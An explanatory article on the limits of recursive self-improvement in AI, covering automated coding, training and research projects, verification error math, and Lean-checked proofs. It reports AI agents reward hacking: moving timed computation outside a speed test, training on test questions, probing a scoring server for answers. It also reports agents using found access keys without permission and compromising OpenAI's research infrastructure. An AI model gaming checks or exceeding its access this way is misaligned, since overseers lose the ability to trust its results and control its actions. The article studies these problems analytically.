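# Limits of recursive self-improvement in AI beyond writing code

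## What is recursive self-improvement, and why did it start with code?

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which in turn help build even more capable ones. The idea is about sixty years old and was speculative for most of that time. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) says the process now seems plausible because the best models can program, do mathematics and research, use tools, and work coherently for long periods. AI companies have started to pursue it.

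Recursive self-improvement has gone furthest in writing software, where a machine can check much of the result by running it. Building better AI also takes other kinds of work, such as choosing problems, judging evidence, running expensive experiments and making chips. People disagree about how far the process can extend into that work.

### From Good's argument to present usage

The mathematician I. J. Good described recursive self-improvement before anyone had a prospect of trying it. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, then, for a little more money, a baby Newton. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected "explosive" progress to follow, far faster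 than any science had ever moved, and guessed that it would happen in 1978. He also considered a "ceiling", under which machines would be superb at retrieving information but uninspired at everything else, though he bet against it. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good machine would make slow progress on them.

Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) gave the argument the form that people still quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, quote Good's qualification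 that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good's argument gives a reason to expect each generation of machines to be better than the last, but it does not establish how much better, how soon or for how many generations. Suppose each generation is 50% more capable than the one before, on some agreed scale. After ten generations, capability has grown about 58-fold, and it keeps growing. If the gain instead halves each time, from 50% to 25% to 12.5% and so on, each machine still designs a better one indefinitely, but capability never exceeds about 2.4 times its starting level. Both cases are consistent with Good's premises. Those premises also cover only the design of machines, and a designer still needs materials, equipment and time to test the design.

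Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wrote a long report on this gap, starting from Good's paragraph. He recast the intelligence explosion as a question about the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment", meaning what a mind gains when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Yudkowsky also popularised the term "recursive self-improvement".

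Today many people reserve the term for AI that improves itself without human involvement. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses it in its essay *When AI builds itself* to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". Press usage is similar. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, defines it as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance.

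### Helping, doing a step, and building the successor

Talk of AI "building itself" tends to blur three situations that differ a good deal in what people still do.

In the mildest form of recursive self-improvement, AI assists people. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic's staff decided what code to write, asked chatbots for short pieces of it, then read the output and pasted it into their own editors.

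In other cases, AI carries out a whole step. A person states a goal, and the system works out the method and returns a finished result for approval. Scribner relays an OpenAI employee's account of something close to this. According to the employee, the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments that people direct. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged as of May 2026, and agents now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents.

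To build its successor without people, an AI system would have to decide which steps to take and carry out all of them. Anthropic calls this "closing the loop" and gives its date as "20XX?". In September 2026, the company judged that its newest model did not seem close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones.

An AI assistant that only helps its developers can still lead them to build a better assistant sooner, so recursive self-improvement can start while people are still part of the process. Evidence that it has started does not show that it will run without them.

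### How developers make a model

A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces in response to other text. Developers set the weights in stages, and AI can contribute at each stage.

Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on data that included public text from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models, according to its *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the models. Anthropic removed duplicates from the data, then classified and filtered the rest. The use of synthetic data creates a small loop, since the output of existing models helps train the next.

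The next stage is pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across the whole collection, and the training software adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. This gives the model its broad knowledge of language, facts and programming. Post-training then trains the model to follow instructions and finish tasks, guided partly by people who compare answers and select the better one, and partly by automatic scores.

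Throughout training, developers save snapshots of the model and test how capable and how dangerous they are. They then deploy the model, which means releasing it to users with whatever safeguards they add. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to everyone, with stricter safeguards in areas such as biology, and Mythos 5.1 to vetted users.

These stages require a great deal of work that never appears in the finished model. Anthropic divides this work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next).

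### Learning from an automatic score

Self-improvement depends on an evaluator to tell better results from worse. An evaluator is anything that scores a candidate result, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a learned judge or a person. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from these scores. When a machine can compute the score by checking the answer, practitioners call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

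When a model trains on a programming problem that comes with tests, it writes several different programs, say eight. A computer runs the tests and scores each program 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If two pass, the average is 0.25. In one common version of the method, the training software subtracts this average from each score, which leaves +0.75 for the two successes and −0.25 for the six failures. It then adjusts the model's weights so that text like the successful programs becomes more likely and text like the failures less likely, in proportion to those numbers. Nobody has to read the programs, or even know how to solve the problem. But if all eight pass, or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a large supply of problems that the model can solve only some of the time.

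Salvaggio credits this kind of training with several recent gains, particularly in coding and mathematics. He concludes that a model that gets better at tasks with checkable answers won't necessarily get better at the other tasks it would need to do to improve itself.

### Why code came first

Code suits the method better than almost anything else people write. A computer can run it to find out what it does, instead of estimating whether it looks right. Tests take little computing power and often finish in seconds, so a model can make thousands of attempts while a researcher waits for a single large training run. Examples are also plentiful. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, received roughly a billion code commits, or recorded changes, in 2025. An open project often preserves a bug report, the change that fixed the bug and the tests that confirm the fix, which together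 make a ready exercise for a model.

SWE-bench, a standard benchmark, gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report, then uses the project's own tests to check whether the fix works. Anthropic reports that models went from low single-digit scores to near the top of the scale in two years. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they cannot.

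Mathematics shares many of these advantages, and a proof checker is stricter than any test suite. Code differs because AI development consists largely of software, so a model that programs better can immediately be used to work on the tools that train the next one.

Even within programming, the checkable part improved first. Anthropic considers code good if it works and another engineer can understand it and build on it. Tests can largely determine whether code works, but they reveal little about how easy it is to understand or extend. Many of the company's staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by the following spring, long after Claude had begun producing programs that ran.

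### A test of speeding up training code

Anthropic has given successive models the same exercise for more than a year, and it is a small-scale example of this kind of improvement. The model receives code that trains a small language model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The score is the original training time divided by the fastest time the model achieved while passing every check.

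In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average training speedup of about 3×. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52×. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. A training run that originally took an hour would take about 20 minutes with Opus 4's speedup, 15 minutes with the person's and 70 seconds with Mythos Preview's.

Anthropic discovered in June 2026 that earlier runs of the test had used whatever type of processor was free, so part of each score reflected the hardware. It repeated the test on one fixed processor configuration, with roughly 30 trials per model.

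| Model | Speed-up as first published | Speed-up in the June 2026 re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99× | 3.95× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53× | 16.45× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.09× | 30.75× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 51.91× | 60.81× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 32.64× |
| Claude Mythos 5 | none | 69.61× |

Anthropic's June comparison lists an earlier figure of 42.42× for Mythos Preview, against 51.91× in its April document. The correction changes individual figures but not the trend. Opus 4.8 is an exception to the trend, because a high score depends on persistence as well as skill. Its transcripts show that it typically stopped after a single round of further optimisation, judging the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to those of its predecessor, Opus 4.7, which averaged about 51×.

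The test shows a large gain on identical work, from slightly below what a skilled person achieves in a working day to far above it. It doesn't show that Anthropic now trains its large models 50 or 70 times faster. The size of the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and the company warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. The human figure covers only a working day, so the test doesn't show how the models compare with a person who has a month. Someone else had also already chosen the goal and the measure. METR, an independent evaluator that examined Mythos 5.1, described current models as especially strong where success has a clear, continuous metric and objective feedback is abundant. It suspects that much real AI research relies on sparser and more expensive feedback.

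### When the measure changes as well

Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the criteria or the improvement process also change. With a fixed measure, anyone can compare an old version with a new one, and progress ends when the measure can no longer register improvement. If a system also rewrites the measure, a rising score may mean that the system got better or that the standard got easier, and there is no way to determine which from inside the loop. Nearly all the papers in the survey concern the bounded kind.

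The speed test is bounded, but only because people kept maintaining it. In some runs Mythos Preview moved the relevant computation into a function that ran outside the timed section, so the timer measured little more than a lookup. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture. Anthropic excluded runs that failed validation, had human reviewers check the top scores, and then fixed the processor problem. By September 2026 its models had passed the highest human baselines on many of its automated research tests. The tests no longer provided the information Anthropic needed, so it did not run them for Mythos 5.1. A system building its successor alone would have to catch false scores, repair its tests and recognize when they had stopped being useful.

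### What might hold it back

How far self-improvement can go may depend on how reliably its results can be checked. Outside code and formal mathematics, the available evaluators are weaker, and at the bottom of what Chen and colleagues call the verification hierarchy, a model relies on its own assessment. A model that trains on its own judgement could strengthen its mistakes along with its skills. Research judgement, the skill of choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and dropping dead ends, might not emerge from more training of the present kind. Slow steps, such as human review of code, can hold back the whole process however fast the others become. Experiments need computing power, so more ideas are of limited use without the chips to test them. Each advance could also take more effort than the last, as in the case where the gains keep halving. Better software can only partly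 speed up chip factories, power grids and laboratories. Mathematics may also limit what a system can prove about a successor, a question that goes back to Gödel machines, theoretical programs that rewrite themselves only after proving that the change is an improvement.

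## Which parts of AI development besides coding can AI already do?

AI systems have carried out at least part of almost every step in making a model, from mixing training data to writing up results. They have done best in projects where people had already chosen the problem, built an evaluator and prepared working software. The evidence is weakest for building evaluations and for writing up research that other people can trust.

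Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is a first attempt to list all the tasks involved in AI research and development, modelled on a database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. It divides research at a leading AI company into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. These phases contain more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how much of it AI can do. At 0, AI adds nothing; at 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction; and at 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and warns that future systems may make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

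The steps in the table below are broader than Epoch AI's tasks. Almost all of them involve writing code, but working code isn't enough, because a training program can run without errors and still produce a bad model.

| Step | What the work is | How to check success | How long feedback takes | What AI has done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Collecting, generating, filtering and mixing examples | Train a model on the data and test it | Minutes for a tiny model, hours or days for a large one | Rebalanced the examples for a 30-billion-parameter model |
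| Training recipes | Choosing the method, the settings and which snapshot to keep | Train a model with the recipe and test it | The same as for data | Come close to the best human entry in a contest |
| Algorithms | Finding a faster or more accurate procedure | Run it, time it and check the output | Often seconds or minutes | Found procedures that Google uses in its data centres |
| Experiments | Turning a question into a test, running it and interpreting the result | Compare the result with a baseline, ideally on new data | Under two hours per run with small models | Outscored two researchers on one problem |
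| Failures | Finding out why a run crashed or a model scored badly | Remove the suspected cause and run it again | Minutes to hours | Traced a crash that hit tens of thousands of training jobs |
| Evaluations | Choosing questions and scoring rules that reflect a real ability | See whether higher scores go with better performance elsewhere | Long, because it needs results from outside the test | Run small trial tests and detected a misleading score |
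| Writing up | Reporting the method, the findings and the doubts | Compare the claims with the evidence | As long as a careful reader needs | Written reports that other agents act on |

### From training data to written results

Data and recipes are hard to study separately, because the only sure test of either is to train a model. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests them together. An agent gets a small base model, one graphics processor and ten hours to raise the model's score on a given benchmark, such as one for mathematics, science or function calling (writing correctly formed commands to other software). According to Epoch AI's entry on the benchmark, the agent gets no starter code, suggested strategy or human help.

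When AI agents were given four base models to tune for seven benchmarks, the best agent in March 2026 averaged 23.2%, while the versions tuned by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%. On function calling, though, one agent brought Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89%, against 67% for Google's version. The comparison is uneven because the developers had far more time and computing power, but they had to make their models good at many things, while an agent only had to raise one score. Some agents also engaged in reward hacking by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission.

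*EvoMaster* (2026) records a PostTrainBench run in which an agent diagnosed and fixed a training failure. The agent had to train Gemma 3 4B for GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It read the evaluator's code, picked training data from other sources and trained a first model, which scored zero on a trial of 20 questions. From the outputs, the agent found that the model had learned to copy the prompt's instruction instead of answering. It changed the format of the training examples, trained again and reached 30.13% on the full evaluation, with a standard error of 2.17 points. Guessing among GPQA's four choices would score about 25%, so although the agent had clearly fixed the model's inability to answer, it had taught the model little science.

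Faults in a large company's systems can be harder to trace, but a fix is still easy to confirm. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two or three days a person would normally have needed.

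AI has also become good at rerunning other people's experiments. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from the original code and data. According to Anthropic's essay, the success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the top of the scale fifteen months later. But *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026) reports that complete projects remained the hardest category on the Allen Institute for AI's benchmark of scientific work. They also cost much more than data analysis, where the best results cost between $0.18 and $0.44 per problem.

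A new evaluation can't be checked as quickly. An agent can write a hundred questions in a minute, but we need evidence from outside the test to know whether a higher score on them means a more useful model. The EvoMaster trial used 20 questions from an evaluation that people had already written.

Written results are difficult to check for a similar reason. Chen and colleagues say that automated researchers produce fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit. Reports that agents write for one another within a project have a narrower purpose, and the next round of experiments soon shows whether their advice was good. An Amazon system that trained a model over several weeks relied on such reports.

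### A-Evolve-Training: post-training without people

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ran four rounds of post-training on a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA Nemotron model without human intervention. The task came from a public NVIDIA contest in which a model solves logic puzzles by working out a hidden rule, such as one that transforms a string of bits.

Each round used eight agents that started from the same working setup. One left it unchanged, to show how much scores varied by chance. The other seven each tried a different kind of change, such as a new mix of data or a new training schedule. They edited the code, launched the training, fixed failures and recorded the results. A separate agent then summarised all eight attempts and fetched the contest's leaderboard. Another used that summary to rewrite the instructions for the next round.

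The agents kept no memory between rounds. Successful recipes were added to the instructions but never replaced the original setup, so the system could directly compare a recipe from round four with one from round one. Shi and colleagues had first tried a setup closer to a human team, in which a data agent, a training agent and an evaluation agent passed work along. They think it failed because unmeasured changes built up until nobody could tell which one had affected the score.

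The system worked with two scores. It calculated an internal development score itself, and the contest's leaderboard provided an outside one.

| Round | Main approach | Internal score | Contest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Setup prepared by people | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Adjust basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combine improvements and measure random variation | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Improve the weakest type of puzzle | 0.93 | 0.85 |
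| 4 | Rebalance the types of puzzle | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, where the model had been stuck at about 0.65. They raised that score to as much as 0.82 and the overall internal score to a record, but the contest score barely moved. The agents then tried giving the same puzzles less weight. This lowered the internal score on equations but not the contest score, so equations were evidently not limiting the model's contest performance. The agents were next told to look for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the contest score. The resulting entry scored 0.86 in the contest, against 0.87 for the top human entry, and ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026.

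The system worked out which improvement was misleading and chose a better direction. Shi and colleagues regard this change of strategy as a discovery, because the system revised what it counted as evidence. They are partly right, but the system followed fixed rules written by people. Those rules already made the leaderboard authoritative and required the system to use the gap between the two scores as a warning, so it didn't have to discover that the outside score mattered more.

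People also supplied the base model, the data pipeline, and the training and evaluation code, and checked that everything worked. Their setup scored 0.80 before the agents began, and the agents raised the score by 0.06, to 0.86. The system used the public leaderboard to choose its recipes, so 0.86 could overstate how good they are, although human entrants could use the leaderboard in the same way.

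Model size matters because it limits how often an agent can repeat an experiment. Earlier public demonstrations of automated AI research mostly used models of about 124 million parameters. At that size a training run can take five minutes, so an agent that doubts a result can repeat it. At 30 billion parameters, each repeat occupies a cluster for hours or days, so an agent has to choose its experiments carefully. Shi and colleagues also ran the system on models of 120 billion and 550 billion parameters. It completed the process, but the contest had no human results at those sizes for comparison. The evidence that it can compete with people therefore comes from one campaign, on one base model and in one contest.

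### Anthropic's weak-to-strong project: a research question with a score

AI agents in an Anthropic project had to invent methods, as well as tune them, for using a weak model to train a stronger one without limiting it to the weak model's level. This task stands in for an AI safety problem, since people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a half-billion-parameter model as the teacher and a four-billion-parameter model as the student. In the main task, the teacher looked at pairs of chatbot answers and labelled the better one, with many mistakes, and the student learned from those labels. The project measured success as the share of a performance gap that the student recovered:

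(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best score − teacher's score)

The "best score" is the score the same student gets when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the best score is 80%. A student that scores 64.6% has recovered 0.23 of the 20-point gap, and one that scores 79.4% has recovered 0.97.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked a total of 800 hours over five days and recovered 0.97. The agents cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour. They proposed ideas, trained models, sent predictions to a scoring server, and shared findings and code. One of their methods recovered 0.75 by keeping only examples where the teacher's label matched the student's internal grouping of similar texts.

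The agents had advantages that make the comparison with the researchers less direct than it appears from the numbers. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. The researchers were also adapting old methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones and started with the researchers' code.

A bigger problem is that the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test data. In an extreme case, an agent trained many models that differed only in their random starting points, kept the one that scored best by chance and used it to train the next set. Some agents extracted correct answers from the server by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. On coding problems, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Wen and colleagues had not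 predicted any of these tricks, and new ones appeared after they changed the rules. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the project, says the team detected and disqualified the hacked entries.

Results on new tasks are therefore better evidence than the 0.97. The researchers applied the agents' best method for the chat task to mathematics and coding, adjusting its settings but not its design. It recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about double the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse.

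The team also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could have been due to chance. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it had recovered 0.78 on the small models, so the trial did not test the method that had recovered 0.97.

The method that failed to transfer works by estimating when the teacher is likely to be wrong, combining that estimate with the strong model's initial preference between the two answers, and training on the corrected labels. On production data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the preferences poorly, because they only asked the model to pick A or B. The failure fits the researchers' observation that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models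 and data they work with, but one trial can't show that the agents' ideas generally fail at scale.

People chose the problem, the models, the datasets and the scoring rule. They had also worked hard to remove shortcuts from the data, such as a link between a coding problem's difficulty and the correct label. They gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. Without that, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had. More detailed guidance was harmful, because a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing stopped agents from trying a small experiment before committing to a large one.

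Anthropic picked this problem because it had a single objective measure of success, which most AI safety problems lack. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in such research to move from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing evaluations that agents can safely optimise against.

### AlphaEvolve: algorithms that went into use

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for better algorithms, and Google has used several of its results in the computers that train and run its models. Its output is code, but its aim is to find better algorithms than people have found, which is harder than writing a program that works.

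*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a search that a person has to set up by providing a starting program, an evaluator and instructions based on expert advice. Language models then propose changes to the program. The evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best correct ones go into a database. Later requests to the models include programs from this database, so improvements can build on each other. The system also keeps some programs that differ from the current best, in case a less promising approach turns out better.

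One result reported in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) is a simple rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine may run out of memory while much of its processor sits idle, and a better assignment wastes less of both. The new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Google first tested it in a simulator based on past workloads, and measurements after deployment agreed with the simulation.

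AlphaEvolve also found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication that the company's Gemini models rely on. This made the calculation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Those figures imply that the calculation had taken up only about 5% of the training time, so no speedup could have saved more than that. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used routine inside language models, by up to 32.5%. Human experts confirmed that the rewritten version gave correct results for every possible input.

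Gemini models generate AlphaEvolve's proposals, so the reduction in Gemini's training time is a small instance of recursive self-improvement. In 2025, such gains took months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that Google was using the system routinely, including in designing its next AI chips. In two days, it found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The update lists successes, so it doesn't show how often a search finds nothing useful.

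People still decided what to improve and whether to deploy the result. Most importantly, they provided the evaluator, since AlphaEvolve can't search without one. For the data-centre rule, they needed a simulator accurate enough that a rule that scored well in it would also work well on real machines.

### Everyday research at OpenAI

Projects like these show what agents can do after careful preparation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes more ordinary use. By mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were running for a combined 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth of users were each using at least about $7,000 worth. These figures measure activity,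 so six hours an agent spends on a dead end count as much as six hours spent finding a serious bug.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's six phases. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning still made up very little of the output.

Outside coding, the clearest sign of change at OpenAI is in troubleshooting. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions have moved to. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. The number of experiments per researcher also reached its highest level since records began in January 2025,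 but researchers had much more computing power too, so AI agents may not explain the whole increase.

In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed a human to step in at least once.

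People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions.

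## Why does self-improvement depend on how results are checked?

Most of the projects described so far run the same loop. A system proposes a change, an evaluator checks it, the system keeps the change if it passes, and the next round starts from there. A bad change does little harm if the evaluator rejects it, but if it passes, later changes build on it.

Zitong Yang, who wrote a Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI, calls verification "the real gap" on the way to autonomous systems. In Schlak's *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (2026), Yang says a system that can't tell whether its own work is good may stall after the first round. But Jeff Clune, who co-founded a company to build self-improving AI, says solutions to all the obstacles already exist and only need refining.

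### How checking errors add up

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes, of which 50 are real gains and 950 are not. The check passes 90% of the real gains but also 10% of the rest, so the system accepts 45 real gains and 95 false ones. Only 32% of the accepted changes are real. If each real gain makes the system 1% better and each false one makes it 0.5% worse, the system ends up about 3% worse than it started, even though the check judged 90% of the proposals correctly.

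Now suppose a stricter check of the same proposals passes only 1% of the useless changes. The system accepts the same 45 real gains and nine or ten false ones, so 83% of the accepted changes are real. It ends up about 49% better.

The general formula is:

share of accepted changes that are real = p × t ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of proposals that are real gains, t is the share of real gains that pass, and f is the share of the other proposals that pass. When real gains are rare, f matters much more than t because f applies to far more proposals. Raising t from 90% to 100% in the first case would only turn a 3% loss into a 2% gain.

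| Real gains among proposals | Useless changes that pass | Real gains among accepted changes | Result after 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 10% | 32% | 3% worse |
| 1 in 20 | 1% | 83% | 49% better |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 50% | 56% better |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 48% | 4% better |

Better proposals also help, and doubling the share that are real gains is enough for the system to improve even with the lax check. But real gains probably become rarer as a system uses up the easy ones. With the lax check, the system stops improving once fewer than about one proposal in 19 is a real gain, compared with about one in 180 for the strict check. A check that works well early on can therefore become inadequate as real gains become rarer.

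A system can appear to improve even when none of its changes helps. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calculates what happens when a system tries worthless changes on a noisy benchmark and keeps any that beat the current score. After trying 99 changes, it will have kept about four, and its score will have risen by about 2.5 times the benchmark's typical random error. If that error is one percentage point, the score rises by about 2.5 points, but a fresh test shows no gain on average. The calculation assumes that each version's random error is independent, which isn't quite true when every version faces the same questions. The usual protection is a final test on tasks that weren't used to choose the changes.

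A check can also speed up the search for good changes by showing what went wrong. Lu (2026) tested this in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* with a simple search program, without a language model, that repaired small logic programs with eight inputs. When the checker only accepted or rejected each attempt, the search needed 1,094 checks on average. When the checker also returned an input on which the attempt failed, the search needed about ten. But both versions could solve the same 2,187 tasks. Allowing the search to edit more of the program raised the number of solvable tasks from 81 to 2,187. A system that finds answers faster may therefore score higher without becoming able to solve anything new.

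### The verification hierarchy

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how far a loop can trust them. The most reliable ones apply to the fewest tasks.

| Evaluator | What a pass means | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the stated assumptions | Writing a complete formal proof, then computing time to check it | A formal statement that differs from what people meant |
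| Tests, benchmarks and other measured results | The result worked in the cases tried | Seconds for a small program, days for a large training run | Untested cases, and tricks that exploit the test |
| Model judge | The result resembles work that the judge rates highly | A few calls to a model | Errors that look convincing |
| A model's confidence in its own answer | The model finds the answer likely | Almost nothing | Mistakes the model is sure about |

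Tests record what happened, but the people who write them have to guess which cases matter. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed tests, even though the robot never completed the task it was supposed to learn.

Model judges can score essays, plans and other work that no test covers. In early measurements, they agreed with people about 80% of the time, according to Chen and colleagues' survey, and favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own output. Asking the judge several times doesn't necessarily help. Lu proves that if a check is right at least two-thirds of the time, a majority vote of 83 independent runs is wrong less than 1% of the time. But repeated calls to the same judge aren't independent, because a judge that accepts a wrong answer once will probably accept it again.

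### Mathematics at the top of the hierarchy

Computer-checked mathematics shows how far AI can go outside ordinary programming when the evaluator is very strong. Most of this work uses Lean, a language for writing proofs in enough detail for a small program, called the kernel, to check every step. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains a large body of mathematics that has passed this check.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, was about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Nobody had to read the whole proof first, but people did have to confirm four things that Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, recommends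 asking about any proof written by AI.

The formal statement must match the intended theorem. The Xena post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and the equation holds when all three numbers are zero. For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib already contained a statement that experts had vetted. Newer subjects are harder. One AI-generated library uses about 5,600 lines of essential definitions to state the classification of finite simple groups, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions.

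The code also has to compile, meaning that Lean can process it without errors, and this can take a powerful computer. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, one person who tried to compile it ran out of memory and had to borrow a computer with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof. Two separate tools then confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement rather than a similar one, and several independent checkers accepted the proof itself. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports another full check, which found no errors in any of the 175,187 files.

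The 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 were checked far less uniformly. Its models had worked for an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of the others because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that a proof checker catches. These withdrawals don't show the overall error rate, since mistakes are found only if someone looks for them.

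Lean code doesn't always cover a paper's main claim, either. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and estimates that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved more. Still, a self-improvement loop that checked only whether the Lean code worked could count every such paper as a success.

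The checker can have faults too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a programming error. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it also passed an outdated version of a second checker, which had an unrelated error. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked to, but that AI has become very good at finding them.

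AI then helped strengthen the checker. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote a new checker called con-leche and a proof that it can't accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. A fault in the software that translates con-leche into machine instructions could still cause an error, so the developers also made a version in a different programming language.

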